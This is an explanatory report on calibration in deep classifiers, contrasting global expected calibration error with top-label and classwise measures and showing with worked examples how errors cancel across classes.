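# Per-class and global calibration in deep classifiers

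## Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal in photographs, and gives a probability for every class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the predictions are correct. For example, if a well-calibrated network gives 80% to its answer on each of a thousand photographs, about 800 of the answers should be right. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), pools the predictions for all classes, so a low ECE does not guarantee good calibration within each class.

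### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a deep classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. For example, if the classes cat, dog and toad have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, so here it predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67. With K classes, the confidence is always at least 1/K.

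Softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to one. A difference of 1 between two logits gives one class about 2.7 times the predicted probability of the other, whatever the input. If training pushes the logits further apart, confidence rises even if accuracy does not.

### What calibration asks

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the requirement in terms of a hundred predictions, each with confidence 0.8: eighty of them should be correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if

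P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose accuracy exceeds its confidence is underconfident.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. Fifteen forecasts put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%, so the forecaster was somewhat underconfident at that level. A single forecast of 45% cannot be well or badly calibrated, because it is compatible with either outcome, and only a long run of forecasts can show a mismatch.

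Calibration matters most when somebody acts on the probability. Suppose a false alarm costs four times as much as a missed case. If the probabilities are calibrated, raising the alarm only when the probability of a real case exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8, minimises the expected cost. If they are not, somebody has to search for a better threshold and, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, search again each time the costs or the mix of classes change.

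### Computing the error

Confidence varies continuously, so a test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same value, and nobody can check the definition directly at each p. The usual remedy is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. ECE splits the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and compares, within each, the average confidence with the accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

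In this formula, n is the number of test cases, nₘ is the number whose confidence falls in bin m, accₘ is the fraction of those cases that the model classified correctly, and confₘ is their average confidence. Bins with more cases get more weight.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which the predictions for nine images of cats, dogs and toads fall into only three of five bins.

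| Bin | Confidence of each prediction | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 right; 0.51 wrong | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 2/9 × 0.045 = 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64 right; 0.63 wrong | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.062 | 4/9 × 0.062 = 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85, 0.83 right; 0.92 wrong | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 3/9 × 0.200 = 0.067 |

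The last column adds up to 0.104, so confidence and accuracy differ by about ten percentage points on average. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the top bin, where the model classified one dog as a toad with confidence 0.92.

The model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two, so without the absolute value in the formula these gaps would partly offset each other and the score would drop to 0.049. Errors within a bin can still cancel, because the formula averages over each bin before taking the absolute value.

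ECE also ignores the probabilities of the classes the model did not predict. For one of the dogs, the model gave 0.64 to "dog", 0.26 to "toad" and 0.10 to "cat". Only the 0.64 enters the score, so swapping the other two numbers would not change the ECE. The score also doesn't depend on which class the model predicted. A correct "cat" at 0.85 and a correct "toad" at 0.83 fall in the same bin and count alike. This report uses the name global ECE because the measure pools all classes; some authors call it confidence-ECE.

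### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one bar or point for each bin. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the nine-image example, two points fall below the diagonal and the middle one, at confidence 0.69 and accuracy 0.75, lies above it. Global ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

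A plain reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a handful of them. Careful authors therefore print a histogram of confidence next to it. Some diagrams also plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's average confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can make even a perfectly calibrated model appear off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width.

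### Calibrated but useless

A model can have an ECE of zero without having learned anything about its inputs. Pavlovic gives the example of ten images, of which seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A model that ignores the images and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is right seven times in ten, so its ECE is 0. The same holds for any model that always outputs the overall class proportions. The equivalent in forecasting is climatology, which means quoting the long-run average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness". Sharpness is the concentration of the probabilities on few outcomes, and they argue that a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

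Calibration should be reported with a second measure, such as accuracy or a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and log-loss. The Brier score adds up, over all classes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. For example, suppose it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind. A forecaster who reports a 70% chance of rain on those days has an expected Brier score of 0.42. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.50, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.60.

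On the ten images, the constant model, which assigns 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to toad, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.46. A second model classifies all ten correctly, assigning 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others. It is underconfident, so its ECE is 0.10, but its Brier score is 0.015. Ranking the two by ECE alone would put the constant model first, even though its predictions don't depend on the image.

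The Brier score gets this right because it penalizes two failings. A proper scoring rule splits into a calibration loss, for the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, for giving the same probabilities to cases of different classes. The constant model's 0.46 is all refinement loss. In a ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a Brier score of 0.71 divides into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards could remove the 0.19, but reducing the rest would take a better classifier. For the same reason, they advise reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule.

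### Recalibration and temperature scaling

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities of a model that has already finished training, using labelled cases held out from the training set. The network's own weights stay as they are. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 draws the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier, the confidence of 0.67 becomes 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), temperature scaling is the only method that preserves the predicted class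 among those that apply one linear transformation to the logits. The same T applies to every class and every input.

Practitioners usually choose T by minimising log-loss on the held-out cases. This helps even though most networks already train on log-loss. The usual explanation is that a network with millions of weights can overfit its training data and become overconfident, while a single number fitted to fresh data has little room to overfit, though Mattei and Loureiro think the causes of overconfidence are more complicated. Log-loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any simple search finds the minimum. But if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out cases, log-loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, and the procedure will push confidence towards 100%. A model can easily get every case right by luck when the held-out set is small, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures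 below 1.

### How ECE became the standard

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE for binary classifiers in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They sorted the predicted probabilities of the positive class into ten bins and compared each bin's average with the fraction of positive cases in it. Later work usually cites their follow-up paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, for the definition. Guo and colleagues extended ECE to multiclass networks by replacing the probability of the positive class with the confidence, and used fifteen bins.

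In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. This was the accepted view until Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. Most of the networks they tested across image and text datasets had an ECE between 4 and 10%, and the ResNet's was 16.53%.

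"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) found that greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration, as were batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and a weak penalty on large weights. Guo et al. did not claim to have proved a cause, but they proposed a mechanism. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log-loss on those images rose, so the network's accuracy improved as its probability estimates got worse.

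Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% and left its test error at 27.83%. Of the six recalibration methods tested, it had the lowest ECE in ten of the fifteen image experiments. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a full matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the held-out data and raised the same ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. This is good evidence that a single fitted parameter can correct most of the pooled calibration error. But because the ECE was pooled across all hundred classes, the experiment does not show how well each class was calibrated.

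Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who used the same one-parameter adjustment in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. Temperature scaling is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and ECE is still a common measure of calibration despite years of criticism. Overconfidence is less universal than it was in 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer architectures ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes.

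## How errors in different classes cancel in the global score

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 images into three classes, A, B and C, and gives only three different sets of probabilities. The table shows how many images get each set and which classes those images belong to.

| Probabilities for A, B, C | Images | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
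| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 200 | 140 | 20 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 180 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 600 | 60 | 60 | 480 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 210 | 260 | 530 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The confidence is always 0.8, so all the predictions fall into one bin. The classifier gets 140 + 180 + 480 = 800 of them right, so accuracy equals confidence and the global ECE is 0. But the classifier is right 70% of the time when it predicts A and 90% of the time when it predicts B. A confidence of 0.8 implies 160 correct answers in each group of 200. The classifier gets 20 fewer than that for A and 20 more for B, and these errors cancel when the predictions are pooled.

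At a confidence of 0.8, a user who relies on individual answers would expect 40 of the 200 images labelled A to be wrong, but 60 are. Temperature scaling would not correct this. A single temperature changes the confidence of all three groups equally, and because 80% of the answers are right overall, log-loss is already lowest at a confidence of 0.8. A temperature fitted on held-out images with the same proportions would therefore be 1.

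### Top-label calibration

The remedy is to ask for calibration within each predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call a model top-label calibrated if

P(prediction correct | predicted class = k, confidence = p) = p, for every class k and every p.

The top label is simply the predicted class. The only change from the definition in the previous section is that the probability now also depends on which class the model predicted. The corresponding score, top-label ECE, splits every confidence bin by predicted class:

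Top-label ECE = Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / n) · |accₘₖ − confₘₖ|

Here nₘₖ is the number of test cases for which the model predicted class k with a confidence in bin m, while accₘₖ and confₘₖ are the accuracy and average confidence on those cases. It comes to the same thing to compute an ordinary ECE on the predictions of each class and then average these, weighting each class by how often the model predicts it. With unlimited data and ever narrower bins, the score approaches the expected value of

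|P(prediction correct | predicted class, confidence) − confidence|.

For the 1,000 images, top-label ECE is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. The stated confidence is off by four percentage points on average, although the global score is zero.

The names for global calibration, which pools predictions across classes, are inconsistent and can mislead. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "confidence calibration" for it, but most papers just write "calibration" and "ECE". Others call it "top-label" calibration. Hekler and colleagues, for example, use that term for a measure that ignores which class the model predicted. A low "top-label ECE" may therefore be a low global ECE, and readers have to check the formula to find out.

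### Why the global score is never the larger one

Global ECE cannot exceed top-label ECE when both use the same bins. To see why, take a single bin m. The correct answers in the bin are the correct answers for each predicted class added together, and the same goes for the confidences. Therefore

nₘ (accₘ − confₘ) = Σₖ nₘₖ (accₘₖ − confₘₖ).

The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

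nₘ |accₘ − confₘ| ≤ Σₖ nₘₖ |accₘₖ − confₘₖ|.

Summing over all bins and dividing by n gives global ECE on the left and top-label ECE on the right. In the example, the left side is |−20 + 20 + 0| = 0 and the right side is 20 + 20 + 0 = 40, or 0.04 after dividing by 1,000. Gupta and Ramdas use Jensen's inequality to prove the same result for exact probabilities, without bins.

Global ECE equals the top-label calibration error when, in every bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy have the same sign for all classes. This is the case when a network is overconfident about every class. Global ECE is lower than the top-label error when the network is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others at similar levels of confidence, because these gaps partly cancel.

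Once recalibration has closed the pooled gap in a bin, if any class gaps remain there, some must be positive and others negative, because they add up to zero. A very low global ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that each class is well calibrated.

There is a limit to how much can cancel, and it depends on the confidence. Take a bin with confidence p and no pooled gap. The worst case is a model that is always right when it predicts certain classes and always wrong when it predicts the others. For the pooled accuracy to equal p, the predictions that are always right must make up a share p of the bin. Their gap is 1 − p, the gap of the rest is p, and the average gap is

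p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The room for cancellation is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.32 at 0.8, 0.095 at 0.95 and about 0.02 at 0.99. A network that is nearly always confident and correct therefore has little room for cancellation on average, but its confidence may still be far off for a class it seldom predicts.

### The argument from what the user is told

Gupta and Ramdas give an example close to this limit. Two kinds of patient are equally common, and a model predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, both with confidence 0.6. The prediction is correct for 20% of the first kind and all of the second. The pooled accuracy is (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6, so global ECE is 0. But confidence differs from accuracy by 0.4 for each kind, so top-label ECE is 0.4.

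Gupta and Ramdas argue for the stricter notion with the example of a patient who is told "disease D, 60%". If the model is only globally calibrated, then among all the people given any diagnosis at 60% confidence, 60% have the disease the model named. The patient wants to know how many of the people told "disease D, 60%" have D. Global calibration doesn't guarantee that this share is 60%, because most people in the larger group may have been told they have a different disease. A classifier always reports a class together with its confidence, and they see "no apparent justification for not conditioning on both".

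They make the same point about a model that grades cancers. If it predicts grade III with 95% confidence, a doctor may recommend invasive treatment, and would want to be sure that only 5% of patients treated on such a prediction do not have grade III. Global calibration does not ensure this. Suppose a quarter of the model's 95% predictions are for grade III. Then 20% of these could be wrong and the model would still be globally calibrated at 95%, as long as its 95% predictions for the other grades were always right.

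The argument is convincing when a decision depends on the class, but not every decision does. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) defends the pooled notion for uses such as selective classification, in which a system answers when its confidence is high and abstains otherwise. If all mistakes are equally bad, the operator needs only the overall accuracy at each level of confidence, and the 0.8 in the 1,000-image example is correct for that purpose.

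The confidence of 0.8 is correct only for that mix of images. Suppose the classifier moves to a new collection, where it predicts A 600 times and B and C 200 times each, with the same accuracy for each predicted class as before. The pooled accuracy is now 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the global ECE rises from 0 to 0.04. The errors cancelled in the old collection because the classifier predicted A and B equally often. So even an operator who doesn't care about individual classes has some reason to check calibration for each one.

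The argument for conditioning on what the user is told extends beyond the predicted class. If a patient sees the whole list of probabilities, it requires full calibration, which means that among cases given the same probability vector, the classes occur in exactly those proportions. Gupta and Ramdas regard this as infeasible to achieve, or even to check, once there are four or five classes. Top-label calibration is a compromise between what a user might want and what can be checked on a test set, and it fits best where the user sees only one class and its probability.

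### Rare classes

A class can also be badly calibrated without affecting the score much, even if nothing cancels. Suppose a model predicts a class 1% of the time, and its confidence is 40 percentage points too high whenever it does. The class adds 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 to top-label ECE and at most that much to global ECE. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had a global ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, so an extra 0.004 would be hard to notice.

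Top-label ECE has the same problem because it also weights classes by frequency. *Socrates Loss* (2026) warns that well-populated classes may overshadow small ones in ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon et al., 2019) points out that a score based on the highest probability also gives more weight to the classes in which the model places most confidence. A network that usually mistakes wolves for dogs will rarely predict "wolf", so its wolf predictions will count for little even if the test set contains as many wolves as dogs.

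A forest cover dataset shows how this can happen in practice, although the model was not a deep network. The task is to predict which of seven types of forest cover grows in a place from cartographic data. Two types account for about 36% and 49% of the 581,012 cases, and the most common type is roughly a hundred times as frequent as the rarest. Gupta and Ramdas trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it reached an accuracy of around 95%. Its calibration error, computed separately for each predicted class, was much higher for the three rarest types than for the common ones. An average weighted by frequency mostly reflects the two common types, for which the model was better calibrated.

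Publishing the error of each class beside the average, or giving all classes equal weight, makes such gaps easier to see. With ten classes and equal weights, the 40-point gap would add 0.04 to the score instead of 0.004. The results are noisier, however, because the error of a rarely predicted class is estimated from few cases and is partly due to chance.

### The probabilities below the highest

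Like global ECE, top-label ECE ignores the probabilities of classes the model did not predict. In the opening example, the classifier gives C a probability of 0.1 on each of the 200 images it labels A, but 40 of them (20%) belong to C. If all 60 mislabelled images had belonged to C, three times as many as the probabilities imply, top-label ECE would still be 0.04.

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, illustrate why this matters with a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. Suppose it gives the four grades probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for one tumour and 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for another. It predicts grade 1 with confidence 0.5 both times, but the probability of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 for the first tumour and 0.4 for the second. The risk of withholding a needed aggressive treatment is therefore twice as high for the second. Both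 scores treat the two predictions as identical and measure only whether grade 1 is right half the time.

The same can happen when the confidence is high. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car with two possible classifiers. For the same picture, both give 0.9 to "no creature", but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". The car might have to react differently, because pedestrians and animals behave differently.

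Scores that use only the top prediction can miss more calibration error when the other classes have more probability. At a confidence of 0.99, only 0.01 remains for all the other classes, whereas at a confidence just above 0.5, the second class can have almost as much probability as the top one. When Nixon and colleagues increased label noise (wrong labels in the data), the networks became less confident, their second and third choices were right more often, and ECE became a worse approximation of the calibration error over all probabilities. Ignoring the lower-ranked classes therefore matters most for hard or ambiguous tasks, where users have most reason to look beyond the first answer.

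### How much cancels in real networks

Gupta and Ramdas examined a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs and 10,000 test images. They sorted the network's confidences into ten bins of equal width. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same, so the bin looked calibrated. But the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted class 1 and about 0.9 when it predicted class 8, so overconfidence in one class helped offset underconfidence in the other, much as in the two-disease example.

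The numbers for this bin are unreliable, though. An appendix to the same paper puts the gap for class 1 at roughly 0.15, which does not fit an accuracy of 0.2 at a confidence of 0.545. The bin also holds few images, since about 92% of the test images fell in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, and none in the lowest. That leaves about 800 images for the other eight bins, an average of about ten per class in each bin. With ten images, chance alone can easily move the accuracy by 15 points.

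The top bin provides better evidence, although its gaps are smaller. The pooled gap in this bin was about 0.01, but the gap was about 0.05 for images the network predicted as class 4. These were roughly 8% of all test images, or about 800, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The top bin also affects the overall score more than the middle bins do, despite their larger gaps, because it has more weight.

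Gupta and Ramdas then compared the two scores for four networks on CIFAR-10: the same ResNet, a 110-layer ResNet, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet. They repeated the calculation for every number of bins from 5 to 25, since the result depends on this choice. Top-label ECE was clearly higher than global ECE for most settings, both before and after recalibration, and was often two to three times as high. Part of the difference is due to chance, because splitting the bins by class leaves fewer images in each part, which inflates the estimate.

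The ratio makes the errors seem larger than they were. With fifteen bins, the four networks had a top-label ECE between 0.023 and 0.029 before recalibration, so their confidence was off by less than three percentage points on average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top-label ECE was between 0.103 and 0.127. All of these networks came from earlier work by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared several training losses. Gupta and Ramdas chose the versions trained on the Brier score because it was one of the two losses that gave the best calibration in that comparison. Networks trained on log-loss, as most are, may behave differently.

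Other measurements show how much the ratio varies. Nixon and colleagues computed ECE both in the usual way and with the classes kept apart. On CIFAR-10, before any recalibration, separating the classes raised the score from 0.024 to 0.030, a much smaller increase than Gupta and Ramdas found. On ImageNet it raised the score from 0.067 to 0.224, but this does not show that more than two thirds of the true error cancels. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that, with ImageNet's thousand classes, a test set of 25,000 images leaves about 25 predictions per class to spread over fifteen bins, too few for a reliable estimate.

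Kull and colleagues also found classes that err in opposite directions after applying temperature scaling to a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The pooled error was so small that a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject global calibration. However, the probabilities for class 2 were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were off in the opposite direction. They checked both classes' probabilities on all test images, whichever class the network predicted. They attribute the failure to temperature scaling itself, which cannot treat classes differently.

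### Cancellation between other groups

The same proof applies if one splits the cases in a bin by any other property, such as the patient's age or the brightness of the photograph, so the resulting score is also at least as high as global ECE. Predicted classes are the easiest groups to check because every prediction includes its class.

In *Local Calibration*, Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021) measured cancellation in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each image, they averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over similar images in the same confidence bin, using a second network to judge similarity. In the bin with the smallest pooled gap, 0.0061, the average local gap was 0.0411, nearly seven times as large. In the bin with the largest pooled gap, 0.0746, the average local gap was 0.0629. Large errors of opposite sign had cancelled in the first bin, while most errors in the second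 had the same sign.

The groups need not be known in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that searches for regions of the input space where a model is consistently over- or underconfident. They first tested it on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's error estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.95. They then applied it to twelve large language models on four benchmarks and found both overconfident and underconfident regions in many of the combinations. In others, the model erred mostly in one direction, so little error cancelled in the pooled diagram.

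## Classwise calibration error and per-class reliability diagrams

Classwise calibration is a condition on every probability a classifier gives, not only on the highest. A classifier is classwise calibrated if

P(true class = k | pₖ = p) = p, for every class k and every p,

where pₖ is the probability it gives to class k. Among all images that get a probability of 0.1 for "toad", for example, 10% should show toads. The predicted class plays no part in the condition. The classifier will have labelled most of those images as something else, such as "cat" or "dog", and they still count.

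Classwise calibration turns a problem with K classes into K yes-or-no problems, such as toad or not and cat or not. Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan. Someone who cares about a single class, such as malignant tumours, can ask for calibration on that class alone. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) lists this as a separate notion.

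### Computing classwise-ECE

Kull and colleagues introduced the matching score, classwise-ECE, and Nixon and colleagues proposed the same score under the name static calibration error (SCE). The calculation takes one class at a time. For class k, it sorts all n test cases into bins by pₖ, whatever class the model predicted. In each bin it compares the average pₖ with the fraction of cases that belong to class k. It then weights and adds up the gaps as in global ECE, which gives the error of class k. Classwise-ECE is the average of these errors:

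Classwise-ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (bₘₖ / n) · |freqₘₖ − probₘₖ|

Here bₘₖ is the number of test cases whose predicted probability for class k falls in bin m, probₘₖ is their average predicted probability for class k, and freqₘₖ is the fraction of them that belong to class k. Each test case counts K times in the score, once for each class.

The 1,000 images whose global ECE was 0 give the following:

| Class | Probability for the class | Images | Expected in the class | Actually in the class | Gap × share of images |
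|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 140 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 180 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 600 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 50 | 0.01 |

The errors are 0.03 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.01 for C, so classwise-ECE is 0.02.

Classwise-ECE is lower than the top-label ECE of 0.04 for the same images only because it is averaged over the three classes. The probabilities for one image add up to 1, so a class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class. The rows at 0.8 therefore contain exactly the errors that make up top-label ECE, 0.02 for A and 0.02 for B. Classwise-ECE adds 0.02 from the rows at 0.1, which top-label ECE ignores, and divides the total of 0.06 by three.

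Errors can cancel in this score too. The classifier gave C a probability of 0.1 on the 200 images it labelled A and on the 200 it labelled B. If that probability were calibrated within each group, each would contain 20 images of C, but the first contained 40 and the second 10. The row for C at 0.1 combines the two groups, so the excess of 20 and the shortfall of 10 become a net excess of 10.

### Drawing and reading a per-class diagram

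A per-class reliability diagram groups all test cases into bins by their predicted probability for one class. Each bin supplies one point, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the fraction of cases that belong to the class on the vertical axis. With K classes, confidence is never below 1/K, but the probability for one class can be anything from 0 to 1. It is usually small, because the average over all classes is 1/K, so most cases sit near the left edge of the diagram.

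Points below the diagonal mean the model overestimates the probability of the class, and points above it mean the model underestimates it. The word "overconfident" is confusing here. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.1 in cases where it occurs 30% of the time, the point lies above the diagonal, but the model was too sure that these cases belonged to other classes.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a small example with 30 cases, ten from each of three classes. These are the bins for class 1:

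| Probability for class 1 | Cases | Average probability | In class 1 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 |

The model slightly underestimates class 1 at low probabilities and greatly overestimates it between 0.6 and 0.8. That bin produces about 60% of the class's total error of 0.19.

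The bin counts help show which of these gaps to take seriously. Two cases out of seven give a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.71 for the true frequency, which excludes 0.77, so the large gap is probably real. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gap of 0.23, but one case out of three gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so this gap is not evidence of miscalibration. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that such intervals are only rough, because they treat the bins and their averages as fixed in advance.

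In the diagrams for the other two classes, the rightmost bins are empty because the model never gives class 2 a probability above 0.6 or class 3 a probability above 0.8. The empty bins show that the model never predicts class 2 with high confidence, but they aren't calibration errors. The errors for classes 2 and 3 are 0.15 and 0.20, so the classwise-ECE is 0.18.

Kull and colleagues trained a small neural network on a dataset with three classes. Its pooled diagram had only small gaps, as if the network were well calibrated. But the per-class diagrams showed that its probabilities for the first class were too low, while those for the other two were too high between 0.2 and 0.5. These errors largely offset each other in the pooled diagram.

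### Full calibration

Full calibration, which the previous section mentioned, is a condition on the whole list of probabilities at once. If **q** stands for a list (q₁, …, q_K), it requires

P(true class = k | probabilities = **q**) = qₖ, for every class k and every **q**.

Calibration of the full probability vector is also called multiclass, canonical or strong calibration. Of the images given probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for cat, dog and toad, 70% should show cats, 20% dogs and 10% toads.

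A fully calibrated classifier is also classwise calibrated. The images with a probability of 0.2 for "dog" can be grouped by their full list of predicted probabilities. Full calibration means that the frequency of dogs is 0.2 in every group, so it is also 0.2 across all these images. The same argument works for images that share a predicted class and confidence, so full calibration also implies top-label and global calibration.

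None of the weaker notions implies full calibration, and classwise calibration doesn't even imply global calibration. Imagine 900 cases and three classes. In 300 cases the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in another 300 they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and in the rest they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within each set, the model assigns these numbers to the three classes in every possible order equally often. The true frequencies are as follows:

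| Probabilities given | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.34 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.22, 0.18 |

Now take any one class, A for instance, and collect all the cases with the same probability for it:

| Probability for A | Cases | In class A | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 100 + 100 | 32 + 48 | 0.4 |
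| 0.3 | 200 + 100 | 68 + 22 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 + 100 | 2 + 18 | 0.1 |

Class A is perfectly calibrated, and so are B and C because the model treats the three classes alike, so classwise-ECE is 0. But when the model's confidence is 0.4, its accuracy is only 0.32, so global ECE is (1/3) × 0.08, or about 0.027. The per-class calculation combines cases where a class's probability of 0.4 is the highest with cases where it is the second highest. The class occurs less than 40% of the time in the first group and more than 40% in the second, and the errors cancel. Silva Filho and colleagues give a similar example with 40 cases, in which every class is calibrated but accuracy at confidence 0.4 is 0.35.

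A classwise-calibrated model's accuracy can differ from its confidence only when that confidence is 0.5 or less, because a class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted one. This matters little for a network that is nearly always confident. It matters more in hard tasks with many classes, where the highest probability is often below 0.5.

The calibration literature often ranks the notions of calibration by strength. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, call global calibration the weakest, and Silva Filho and colleagues describe global, classwise and full calibration as increasingly strong, apart from rare exceptions. This ranking is fair as a rule of thumb, but strictly speaking, neither global nor classwise calibration implies the other. The 1,000 images are calibrated globally but not by class, and the 900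 cases are calibrated by class but not globally.

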